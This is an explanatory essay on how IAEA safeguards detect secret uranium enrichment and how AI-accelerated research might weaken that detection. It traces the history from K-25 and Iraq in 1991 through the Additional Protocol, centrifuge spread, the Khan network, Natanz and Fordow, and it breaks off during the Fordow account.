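# How AI-accelerated science could weaken the detection of secret uranium enrichment

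## What inspectors look for, and why detection deters

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, a lighter variant (isotope) of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent. The most important threshold for inspectors is 20 per cent. At or above that level, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that verifies states' nuclear declarations, classifies uranium as "high enriched" and counts it as material that could be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

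The same kind of plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material. A plant that enriches natural uranium to 4 per cent uses the same process as one making weapon material, but stops earlier. Outsiders can therefore learn little about an owner's intentions from the presence of an enrichment plant, so inspectors have to check what it produces. Centrifuge plants are the most common modern type. Where their operators have declared a ceiling of 5 per cent or less, inspectors can enter the enrichment halls at short notice to check that nobody has exceeded the declared level, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Safeguards are the agency's legal and technical measures for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

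### Why the watch is on material

A government that wants a bomb has to get the material and then build a device around it. Outsiders mostly watch for the first step because it is easier to detect, according to Allison and Herzog (2025), two political scientists who model the race between concealment and detection in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Enriching uranium, or separating plutonium (the other bomb material) from used reactor fuel, has tended to need large installations or to release traces that others can pick up. Turning the material into a weapon can happen in small laboratories and is much harder to observe.

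When the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn uranium or plutonium into bomb components, it makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process, and finished and tested all the non-nuclear parts. For planning purposes, the nuclear material is therefore the last thing the state lacks, and acquiring it is the last step anyone can hope to detect. Nonproliferation efforts in effect rely mostly on detecting that step. If it became as hard to detect as building the weapon, inspectors would have no equally good opportunity to catch the program later.

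### The treaty and the agreements under it

The legal basis for inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has 191 member states, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and keep their weapons under the treaty, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In the text UNODA publishes, Article II commits all other members never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III commits them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It does not mention enrichment, but Iran and others read it as covering their own enrichment plants. Article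 X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Each state then signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), whose statement of purpose has governed safeguards ever since. Inspectors are to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the risk of early detection is meant to deter states from trying. As the IAEA explained in an early article in its *Bulletin*, the words "purposes unknown" mean that inspectors need to show only that material is missing, not that anyone is building a bomb.

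This arrangement does not include every state. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only particular items, so the agency finding that Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes for them is only that the safeguarded items stayed in peaceful use. According to the IAEA, three treaty members that had renounced nuclear weapons still had no comprehensive agreement in force in mid-2025.

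### Correct and complete

A state with a comprehensive agreement declares its nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors can then ask whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state reported it and in the reported amounts, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing was left out. These questions take different kinds of work. An auditor can check a company's books against its receipts, but the receipts are not much help in finding out whether the company has a second set of books.

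The agency has an orderly method for checking correctness. It treats accountancy as the measure "of fundamental importance", supported by seals, cameras and other surveillance. Operators keep records of every batch, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material. The agency has no such routine for checking completeness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, in practice, the agency analyses the limited information it has, receives voluntary tips from national intelligence services, and investigates a site once there is some reason to suspect it. Those services rely on satellites, intercepts and similar tools, which arms controllers call national technical means.

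From the start, the agency's duty has covered all material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but for about two decades its inspectors concentrated on declared sites. The discovery of hidden programmes in the early 1990s changed that and led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Where a state has both kinds of agreement, the IAEA may, after a long evaluation, draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. In 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, said that 75 states had received this conclusion and another 63 were still being evaluated. The agency offers no such assurance about hidden plants in any other state.

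Inspectors can also lose the ability to verify that a state's declarations are correct. In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it would be unable to conclude even that the country's declared material had not been diverted (IAEA 2026). Iran answered that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

### Significant quantity, timeliness, detection probability

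To turn that purpose into a work plan, the agency had to set numbers for what counts as a significant quantity and as timely detection. It relies mainly on three terms.

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency judges it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for high enriched uranium, 8 kilograms for plutonium, and 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for uranium below 20 per cent, which would still need enriching. The agency uses these amounts to plan inspections. They allow for losses in processing, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses.

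*Timeliness* means that inspectors should discover a diversion before the state could have turned the material into weapon parts, so they have to check more often when the material needs less work. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set detection goals of one month for separated plutonium and high enriched uranium, three months for such material inside irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. Longer intervals may apply where the agency has concluded that a state has nothing undeclared.

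*Detection probability* is the term most likely to mislead. In the 2022 glossary it has a broad definition, the probability of being able to identify an event of safeguards interest, such as the diversion of one significant quantity. But the percentages that go with it, 20 for "low", 50 for "medium" and 90 for "high", belong to something much narrower. They set how many items inspectors should check when they sample a known stock. The formula is

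n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items in the stock, β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors are prepared to accept, and D is the smallest number of items that someone would have to tamper with to remove the amount of concern. Take a store of 100 containers in which a diverter would have to interfere with at least 10. For a 90 per cent chance of picking one or more of the altered containers, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 21 containers to check. Even then the real chance of detection can be lower than 90 per cent, because a measurement may fail to show that an altered container is altered. The 2001 edition was explicit on the scope, attaching its own figures of 90 and 20 per cent to nuclear material accountancy.

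This arithmetic does not apply to a secret enrichment plant, because inspectors have no N, no list of items and no sample to draw for an undeclared plant. When officials or commentators cite a 90 per cent chance of detection, they are at most describing the store of 100 containers. The chance that the outside world would notice a hidden plant in time depends on sources of very uneven quality, and the glossary has no figure for it.

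### The detectability barrier

The chance of detection is supposed to deter secret enrichment, even though that chance is unmeasured. The term "detectability barrier" refers to the idea that a government may decide not to start a secret programme if it expects others to discover the programme before it succeeds. The IAEA counts deterrence among the objectives of safeguards and expects it to increase as the agency's detection capabilities improve, but concedes that the level of deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable".

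Suppose a government values a finished weapon at B and puts the harm from exposure at C, which might include sanctions, an air strike or the loss of allies. If it believes the chance of being exposed in time is p, the secret route looks worth trying only while (1 − p)B exceeds pC, which means p is below B/(B + C). If C is four times B, the government is deterred once p reaches one in five, and if C equals B, once p reaches one in two. Real governments do not calculate like this, but deterrence does depend on the government's own estimate of p, which may be far wrong. Inspectors also have little control over C, because it depends on how other states respond to the exposure.

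North Korea illustrates the second of these. Baker's review of the record found that the older inspection system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but that in every case the programme came to light or the state abandoned it before it had a weapon. North Korea was among those found out, but it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Baker also found no known major failure of the strengthened system, which includes the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, though a programme that has stayed hidden would not be in the record.

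Deterrence matters for only a few governments, because most states do not want a bomb. In an older guide to safeguards, the IAEA described its work as that of an international auditor first and a deterrent second, and considered the deterrent relevant "in very few cases, if any". High compliance among member states is therefore weak evidence that the risk of detection deters, and the evidence has to come from the few states that were tempted to build a bomb.

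### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has studied those few. Most scholars had asked why states want nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) asked how states try to get them and named four strategies: hedging, hiding, sprinting and sheltered pursuit. (His later book divides hedging into three, so *Seeking the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of that book, counts six.) In sheltered pursuit, a state builds its weapon under the protection of a superpower. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Israel in the 1960s as an example. A sheltered state relies on its patron more than on secrecy, so the other three strategies matter more here.

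A hedger is a state that assembles the technical pieces for a weapon without having decided to build one, usually inside a legal civilian programme. Narang considers this very common and names Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran as examples. A hedger has little to hide unless it starts building a weapon, so the chance of detection gives it a reason not to start. Allison and Herzog associate hedging with periods when detection is strong.

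Hiders want to finish a weapon before the world finds out. The detection barrier is aimed at them, and it slows them down even before anyone has found them. In *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), IndraStra's profile of Narang, he argues that the need for concealment makes a programme inefficient, and that the delay "gives you time to detect an illegal new weapons program". Iraq and Libya tried to build weapons in secret and failed, while North Korea succeeded.

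NDU Press (2024), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes sprinting as openly trying to build a bomb as fast as the country's economy and scientists allow. Inspectors have nothing to uncover in a sprint, so the chance of detection matters little. The outcome depends on whether anyone can or will stop the country.

It is debatable how much the risk of detection shapes a state's nuclear strategy. The NDU Press review describes a decision tree in which the strategy depends on yes-or-no questions about threats, alliances, domestic consensus, superpower protection and vulnerability to intervention. Detection has no separate question. It matters through vulnerability to intervention, since a state that nobody would attack or punish has less to fear from being detected. Allison and Herzog give detection a larger role. In their account, states also switch strategies, from hedging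 to hiding when the risk of detection falls, and from hiding to sprinting when they fear exposure. If they are right, weaker detection would do harm first among the hedgers, which are numerous and already have much of what they would need to build a weapon.

### What faster research could change

The barrier has always depended on enrichment plants being large enough, slow enough to build and familiar enough for somebody to recognise one in time. AI-accelerated science, meaning research in which AI systems do a large share of the calculation, design, coding or analysis, could weaken the barrier if research shortcuts one day made plants smaller, quicker to build or unlike anything inspectors had seen before.

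A smaller plant would presumably give outsiders less to notice in any given year. At an unfamiliar kind of plant, they might see things they had no reason to connect with enrichment. Less obviously, a faster project could weaken the barrier even if the plant were just as visible as before. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have an independent one-in-five chance each year of noticing a hidden project. The chance that they notice it at some point is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83 per cent, over eight years, and about 49 per cent over three. In the sketch above, a government that dreads exposure half as much as it wants a weapon gives up once p, the chance of detection, reaches two-thirds, so it would refuse the eight-year project and take the three-year one.

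The barrier could weaken even if the new plant were never built. Because p is a guess, a government might start a secret programme if it merely believed that research had improved its odds of going undetected. That belief could be wrong, and inspectors might catch the programme, but they would still have had one more to find.

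## 1940s to 1991: large enrichment plants and the failure in Iraq

The expectation that somebody would notice a secret enrichment plant owes a good deal to a plant codenamed K-25, which the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. President Roosevelt approved it in December 1942 at an estimated cost of $100 million. The final cost was $500 million, and the plant employed 12,000 workers, according to OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a history from the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

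K-25 consisted of 54 four-storey buildings joined in a U almost half a mile long and more than 1,000 feet wide. It was the largest building in the world at the time and covered 44 acres, according to the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. OSTI gives 60 acres. The figures probably differ because the buildings alone covered about 44 acres (almost 2 million square feet), while a rectangle drawn around the U would cover about 60.

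The builders started with the power station, partly because the generating equipment took so long to arrive. The station was the largest steam-electric plant anyone had built, but it supplied only part of K-25's electricity. It was also a hedge, since the government could sell it to the region's public power company if the enrichment process failed. More than 60 subcontractors worked on the site, and some equipment makers had to build new factories. Wartime secrecy protected the plant's purpose, and new employees could arrive without knowing what their job was for, but secrecy could hardly have hidden the plant itself.

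After the war the United States enriched uranium only by gaseous diffusion until the Cold War ended, and people came to picture enrichment as a plant like K-25. A magazine article of the period, *The Fateful Choice in Uranium Enrichment*, said that the size of diffusion plants and the electricity they needed slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Its argument was more about cost and difficulty than about secrecy. But any country that could afford such an enormous plant would also have had to build it in the open, where American satellites could have photographed it from the 1960s on.

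Around 1960 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warned that the centrifuge, a newer enrichment method, was putting weapons material within reach of "many nations", as Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported. Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission were also worried, and in 1960 they recommended safeguards and secrecy for the technology. But they expected that a non-industrial country would struggle to keep a centrifuge plant completely hidden, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

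### Safeguards for declared sites

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the standard safeguards agreement between June 1970 and March 1971. Its members saw getting nuclear material as the main hurdle to building a weapon, so they concentrated on checking each state's stocks and catching diversions from them. This account comes from *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history by staff of US national laboratories.

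One government on the committee proposed that inspectors should check only what a state had reported, and the others rejected this. But the procedures they wrote gave inspectors little means of looking beyond those reports. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. States had to supply the design of a new plant no later than 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so a government could legally be far along with construction before it told anyone. States did not have to report trade in equipment, or research and manufacturing that involved no nuclear material.

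The agency's one stronger power was to ask for a "special inspection" at other places if the information it had was inadequate. Officials came to see such a request as an accusation, to be made only with a compelling case. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, at the request of a new Romanian government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities.

These limits looked reasonable at the time. Following all uranium from the mine onwards would have been expensive, and the system the committee chose worked well for its main purpose: Rosenthal and colleagues know of no significant diversion of declared material under such an agreement. For undeclared plants, they suggest, there was a tacit assumption that national intelligence services would notice the rare case of cheating and tell the agency where to look. That assumption was easier to hold when enrichment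 required a plant like K-25. Some of the choices of 1970 lost their technical basis, they argue, as the technology became cheaper and more accessible, but nobody revisited those choices until 1991.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), by a former senior safeguards official who led one of the later missions, these took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information about it.

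After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to declare everything it could use for nuclear weapons and gave the IAEA inspection rights that no safeguards agreement provides. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no weapons-usable material, then admitted on 27 April that it had some material and facilities the agency had not known about. The first inspection team arrived in mid-May.

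The inspection team had been briefed to look for a centrifuge programme. At Tuwaitha, which had been wrecked by bombing, it found most of the safeguarded material but no proof of secret enrichment. It also visited Tarmiya, which at least one government had suspected before the war. Iraq said the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for that. They did not yet know what the site was for.

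Between the first and second inspection missions, new intelligence pointed to electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the war and then dropped in favour of diffusion. Veterans of the American wartime programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the nature of Iraq's work started to become much clearer. During the second mission, from 22 June to 3 July, Iraqi officials twice refused inspectors entry to military camps. On the second occasion, team members drove after a departing convoy and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment.

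On 7 July 1991, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq declared three enrichment programmes: electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. Inspectors later established that Iraq had worked on gaseous diffusion as well, until 1987. A second electromagnetic plant was under construction in the north. In September a team found documents in central Baghdad describing work on the weapon itself, and Iraqi officials held the team in a parking lot for days rather than let it leave with the papers. Iraq had carried out some of the secret work in buildings next to those the agency inspected.

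### Surprised by the method

Secrecy and weak legal powers explain much of this failure. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted even if it had learned of the suspicions about Tarmiya a year earlier, because it would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Better guesses about technology would not have provided that evidence.

But the choice of technology did matter, and the clearest sign of this is the first team's briefing. The governments that helped prepare it had suspected enrichment at Tarmiya but were wrong about the method. In the year before the war, several states had been tracking and blocking purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme, so they were watching the modern method while Iraq had made more progress with the old one. By the time of the war, Tarmiya was already operating with nuclear material, while Iraq's centrifuge production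 site was still under construction.

Commentators later called Iraq's method an "obsolete process". Thorne objected that they were ignoring 46 years of progress in other technologies, which could transform an old method for a government that did not much care about cost. He advised people working on nonproliferation "to keep an open mind and not discount any possibility". The United States had given up the method because diffusion was cheaper and more efficient, but a government that wants to build a few bombs in secret has different priorities from one supplying an arsenal and a power industry.

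Iraq's case also shows that a large enrichment plant can go unidentified. Tarmiya was large, and its power supply was out of proportion to its stated purpose. Some of the people who had seen it were suspicious, but nobody identified it correctly until inspectors had walked around it and experts on a forgotten technology had looked at the pictures. This is the strongest historical reason to worry about unfamiliar enrichment methods, because an observable trace helps only if somebody can interpret it. But it is a single case, and poor information-sharing and lack of access would probably have been enough to cause the failure by themselves.

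Baker's observation that hidden programmes have been discovered before producing a weapon holds for Iraq. But Iraq's programme was exposed only because the country lost a war, and the safeguards system contributed little to its discovery.

### Six years to a new protocol

The IAEA first made the changes that its existing agreements allowed. In December 1991 its director general, Hans Blix, told the Board of Governors, the agency's governing body of member states, that no inspectorate could search a whole country without knowing where to look. He said the agency would have to accept outside information, including intelligence, and examine it critically. In 1992 the Board changed the rules so that governments would report new plants much earlier than the old deadline of 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

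In Iraq, the agency's inspectors took environmental samples for the first time. They wiped surfaces and sent the wipes to laboratories that look for minute traces of nuclear material, a technique that only intelligence services had used until then. It soon proved useful again in North Korea, whose safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government said it had separated plutonium once, from a few damaged fuel elements, but the samples indicated that it had done so several times.

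The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores. The agency had previously been averse to outside information, and when officials showed the images to the Board, its members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Blix asked for a special inspection of both places and North Korea refused, so the Board reported it to the Security Council, which could not make it comply either. The agency had detected the violation under the old rules, helped by the suspect activities being at or beside declared facilities, but it could not force North Korea to admit inspectors.

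South Africa, by contrast, had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and it let inspectors go wherever they asked. The agency still needed an experienced team and a great deal of work to verify that nothing was missing from the country's declaration, and it learned how much effort such a check takes even when a government cooperates.

In late 1993 the agency turned these lessons into a reform plan called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures fitted within existing agreements and others needed a new legal instrument, according to training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory. The most important change under existing agreements was to evaluate each state as a whole. Inspectors had previously judged one facility at a time, and no single facility would have revealed Iraq's programme, which was spread among research laboratories, factories and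 production sites across the country. In 1995 the Board also accepted environmental sampling at any place inspectors could already enter.

The new legal instrument was the Model Additional Protocol, the template for the agreements that individual states sign. A committee open to all member states negotiated it between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May. It requires a state to describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, including its future plans and research that uses no nuclear material, and to report the manufacture and export of certain nuclear equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a declared nuclear site, and they can ask for access to other places when they have a question or find an inconsistency. The protocol also permits environmental sampling away from nuclear facilities.

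Governments that worried about the burden on their industries won some concessions. The agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment, with checks on each. The final text requires states to report only exports, without systematic checks, and leaves out "dual-use" goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. About half of the manufacturing list concerns enrichment, because the drafters wanted to cover the many technologies they knew of.

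| Step | Date | Time since Iraq's July 1991 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reporting of new plants | 1992 | Under 18 months |
| Board accepts environmental sampling where inspectors already have access | 1995 | About 4 years |
| Board approves the Model Additional Protocol | May 1997 | Almost 6 years |
| 90 treaty members have a protocol | March 2009 | Almost 18 years |
| 144 states have a protocol in force | June 2025 | 34 years |

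Rosenthal and colleagues consider the formal negotiation quick, and credit the five years of study, field trials and consultation that came before it. Agreement was also easier because Iraq had just lost a war and could not influence the agency's deliberations, the United States pushed hard and accepted every measure for itself, and North Korea kept the problem in the news. Even so, almost six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the approval of the new rules. If an unexpected enrichment technology had led to a working plant within three years, the rules would have come too late for it.

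Governments then brought the protocol into force at different speeds. Australia signed in September 1997 and had its protocol in force that December, while Austria signed a year later and did not have one in force until April 2004, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Algeria signed in 2018 and still had no protocol in force at the end of 2024. By March 2009 protocols were in force in the five recognised nuclear powers and 85 other states, a little over half of the non-nuclear-weapon states with comprehensive agreements. States without one in force included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran, which each had more than one nuclear facility.

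The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 47 states with a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force in mid-2025. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. Evaluation of the state as a whole has also spread slowly. The agency has been refining its method since 2019, and by mid-2025 it had applied the new version to 45 states, all of which had already received the broader conclusion. Satellite images stunned the Board in the North Korean case but are now routine. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

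The protocol is voluntary, so governments can also stop applying it or decline to adopt it. Iran told the agency in February 2021 that it would no longer implement the protocol, according to a chronology by the broadcaster KVIA. The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not require the Saudis to adopt it, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Inspectors could visit Saudi sites on as little as two hours' notice, but only declared ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has defended the deal and says other measures in preparation come close to what the protocol provides.

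## 1960s to 2010s: how centrifuges made plants smaller

During the Second World War, American scientists tried to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin it as a gas, but could not make them run reliably. The Soviet Union built working centrifuges after the war with the help of an Austrian prisoner, Gernot Zippe. American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), this work led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and at Urenco, a consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. When the paper was published, only two diffusion plants were left, one in the United States and one in France.

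In a rough comparison by Wood and colleagues, a centrifuge plant uses little electricity next to a large diffusion plant and gives off little that outsiders can detect, so it is much easier to hide. It also takes up less space and needs fewer workers. Unlike K-25, a centrifuge plant could fit in tunnels on a military base, where Iran later put one. Iran's plant was smaller partly because it was meant to produce less, too little even to keep a power reactor in fuel. But centrifuges gave governments the option of building small plants, which diffusion hardly did.

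Centrifuges were also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so nobody was going to give them up, and any country with a reactor, or plans for one, could claim a legitimate reason to want them. Wood and colleagues think the weakness of safeguards at centrifuge plants went largely unnoticed while only the nuclear powers and their close allies had the technology. Their monopoly ended in the 1970s, when Pakistan obtained it.

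### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Governments responded to the spread of centrifuges mainly with export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive equipment abroad. These controls work only if most countries cannot make the equipment themselves. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that most now can. He reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret studies by the American and British governments. He and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, he told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview.

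Kemp concluded that technology was once a real barrier to building centrifuges, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The tools a centrifuge programme needs were state of the art in the 1950s, when the United States designed its nonproliferation policy, and ordinary industry has since moved well beyond them. He judges that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in his review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries had built enrichment plants without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with few people and modest technical means.

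Kemp no longer expects export controls to stop a determined government, but he makes an exception for states that cannot run a research programme. He names Libya and possibly Iraq, where politics, bureaucracy and institutional culture seem to have held the work back more than any lack of equipment. Export controls can make these internal problems worse. He would keep controls elsewhere too, because they limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. Jenkins adds that controls delay a state, since it has to develop its own machines and solve the problems that come up. Kemp also considers a secret centrifuge plant "enormously difficult" to detect, so if he is right, neither export controls nor the chance of detection can be relied on to prevent one.

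Kemp would therefore focus more on why states want nuclear weapons. Most countries that mastered the centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He attributes this to their ties with other countries and to the stigma on nuclear weapons. Jenkins agrees, and counts only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, by choice or persuasion, well short of a weapon. His count seems to omit North Korea, which would be a third exception.

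Kemp's sample contains only countries that tried to build centrifuges. A government that judged them to be beyond its engineers would not have started a programme, so the sample may make the task look easier than it would be for other countries. The American and British studies help correct for this if they assessed what the technology requires and not just which countries had managed it. The sample is also better evidence about making centrifuges than about hiding them. Italy and Sweden did not have hostile intelligence services searching their territory for a bomb programme, whereas a government that does has to succeed at both making centrifuges and hiding them.

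### The Khan network

Pakistan's programme began with stolen centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied them after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, took them home, and used his European contacts to build a plant that made the material for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old parts and blueprints on the black market to Iran and Libya. Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap, according to Wood and colleagues. North Korea also received centrifuges and designs from Pakistan. The extent of the Pakistani government's involvement is disputed. David Albright, a physicist who has tracked these programmes for decades, thinks the government approved the transfers to North Korea in some form, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010).

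Many analysts thought the Khan affair showed that export controls had failed. Braun and Chyba warned of "proliferation rings", in which developing countries trade nuclear and missile technology and escape the existing controls altogether. Albright was less worried about a repeat, because a network as wide as Khan's is hard to organise and therefore rare.

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, went much further and argued that the network's net effect was good for nonproliferation. He made part of the case soon after the network's exposure, in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005). He noted that the buyers lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. They depended on a few suppliers at the centre, so he argued that the best way to break up the trade was to put pressure on those suppliers. *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread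 of Emerging Technologies* sets out his full argument and also divides the spread of any technology, including AI, into four stages with obstacles at each.

Montgomery argues, first, that the borrowed designs slowed the countries that used them. Khan had stolen plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine it had been planning and adopted Khan's, so it had to redo its plans for the whole enrichment effort. Montgomery quotes Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple machines themselves needed an average of two. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties and less industry to solve them. Khan himself said that they lacked the infrastructure, the trained people and the know-how.

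He also argues that because Khan's customers all needed the same parts, anyone who knew what the parts were could watch for them. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They had penetrated his network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could follow a consignment from the factory to the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, and have the ship stopped. They let the network run until it seemed dangerous, then closed it down. Its exposure revealed much about Pakistan's programme and the plans of Khan's customers, and helped those who later sabotaged Iran's enrichment with the Stuxnet computer virus. Libya gave up its programme, and most of its equipment went to the United States.

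The comparison of six years with two is weaker evidence than it looks, since Pakistan might have been slow with any design, and the countries that built a simple machine in two years may just have been better at engineering. The evidence for an intelligence trail is firmer, because agencies followed one from beginning to end in the Libyan case. But those agencies had a source inside the network as they followed the parts to Libya, and it is hard to know how much they would have learned from the parts alone.

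Kemp and Montgomery can both be right. Kemp says that many countries can build centrifuges without help, and Montgomery says that seeking help slows countries down and exposes their programs. The difficult case for inspectors would then be a capable country that seeks no help, and Montgomery's evidence has little bearing on that case.

### Natanz, 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012), a case study from the US National Defense University, opens with this event, and most accounts treat it as the moment of discovery. President Bush said in March 2004 that Iran's programme had come to light "because a dissident group pointed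 it out to the world" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran*, 2006).

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar who founded the Arms Control Wonk website, has argued repeatedly that Iranian exiles did not discover Natanz. His main evidence is a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs wrote that American analysts had suspected for about a year, from satellite images and information about purchases, that Natanz was an enrichment plant, and that the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates around the middle of 2002. The agency's director general confirmed the timing. The exiles went public a few weeks later and mistakenly described the site as a plant for making fuel. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, points out that it was first publicly identified as a centrifuge plant in December 2002, by Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and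 International Security, a Washington research group.

Lewis is guessing when he suggests that someone leaked the American findings to the exiles, but the rest of his timeline has good support. He completes it in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) with the journalist Ron Suskind's account that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Khan network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the network's customers. Lewis thinks the public story lasted partly because officials did not want to reveal how much they knew.

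Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building centrifuge plants. It told the IAEA that it had received the first blueprints and parts in 1987, which would mean the programme had been secret from inspectors for more than 15 years. American officials had warned before 2002 that Iran was using its civilian energy programme to acquire the means of making weapon material. They apparently knew that Iran wanted to enrich uranium some years before they knew where the plant would be.

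The discovery did come while Natanz was still under construction, and the main plant did not start operating until February 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran had to declare the site and admit inspectors, who later found enrichment experiments that it had never reported.

### Fordow, 2009

Iran could not easily have made weapon material at Natanz without inspectors noticing. American officials reasoned that if Iran wanted a bomb, it would build a second plant in secret, and they and their allies spent several years looking for one. They found it in a tunnel complex on a Revolutionary Guard base near the city of Qom. President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the discovery on 25 September 2009, and officials explained its history the same day in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials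 on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009).

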